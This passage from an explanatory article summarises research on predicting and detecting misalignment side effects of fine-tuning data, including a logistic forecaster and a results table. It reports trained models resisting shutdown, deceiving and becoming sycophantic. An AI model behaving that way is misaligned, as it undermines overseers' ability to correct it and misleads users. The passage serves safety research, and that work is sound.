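Part of the model's advantage came from a good default answer. When it didn't name the behaviour the search had targeted, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 67 per cent of the datasets produced. When only the targeted behaviour counted as correct, the people scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

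The search used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the researchers tried. The most surprising datasets transferred less often. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

The side effects that Ye and colleagues collected show that a careful reader can miss one. A second person who checks every mile example for accuracy might not notice that, taken together, the answers will also make the model more apologetic. Because Ye and colleagues searched for side effects, their collection doesn't show how often an ordinary set of 150 examples has one.

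### Forecasting misalignment before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict harmful side effects from the training data. They assembled more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase one failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more than harmless training does. Models wrote some of the datasets for the experiment, and other datasets were public chat data with bad examples mixed in.

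Their forecaster combines four measurements into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\left(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b\right).$$

- $\alpha$ is how often this failure increased in earlier training runs.
- $\gamma$ is a language model's rating, after it has inspected the dataset, of how consistently the examples push towards this failure.
- $B$ is the highest such rating for any of the failures.
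- $b$ is how often the model shows this failure before the training.

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss, and the weights $w$ come from earlier runs. The forecaster relies mostly on $B$, which means that a dataset that pushes strongly towards any one kind of misbehaviour is likely to increase others too, as research on emergent misalignment would suggest.

The researchers tested it on five models stronger than any used to set the weights, and on new datasets.

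| Forecaster | Ranking score | Accuracy when half the cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 50% |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | Close to 50% |
| Four measurements combined | 0.80 | 69.7% |

The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. A score of 0.80 is useful for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but the forecaster is still wrong in about 30 per cent of cases when increases and non-increases are equally common.

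Language models did much better in Ye and colleagues' study, where every dataset was known to have some effect and the model only had to pick one from a list. A developer with a new set of corrections doesn't know whether it has any side effects, which is closer to the question Chen and colleagues asked.

The researchers also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a set of 1,000 public chat conversations. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered data added less misalignment than the full set in all four models tested. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results, and all the training datasets had about 1,000 examples, so its accuracy may differ for a large mixture that contains only a few hundred corrections.
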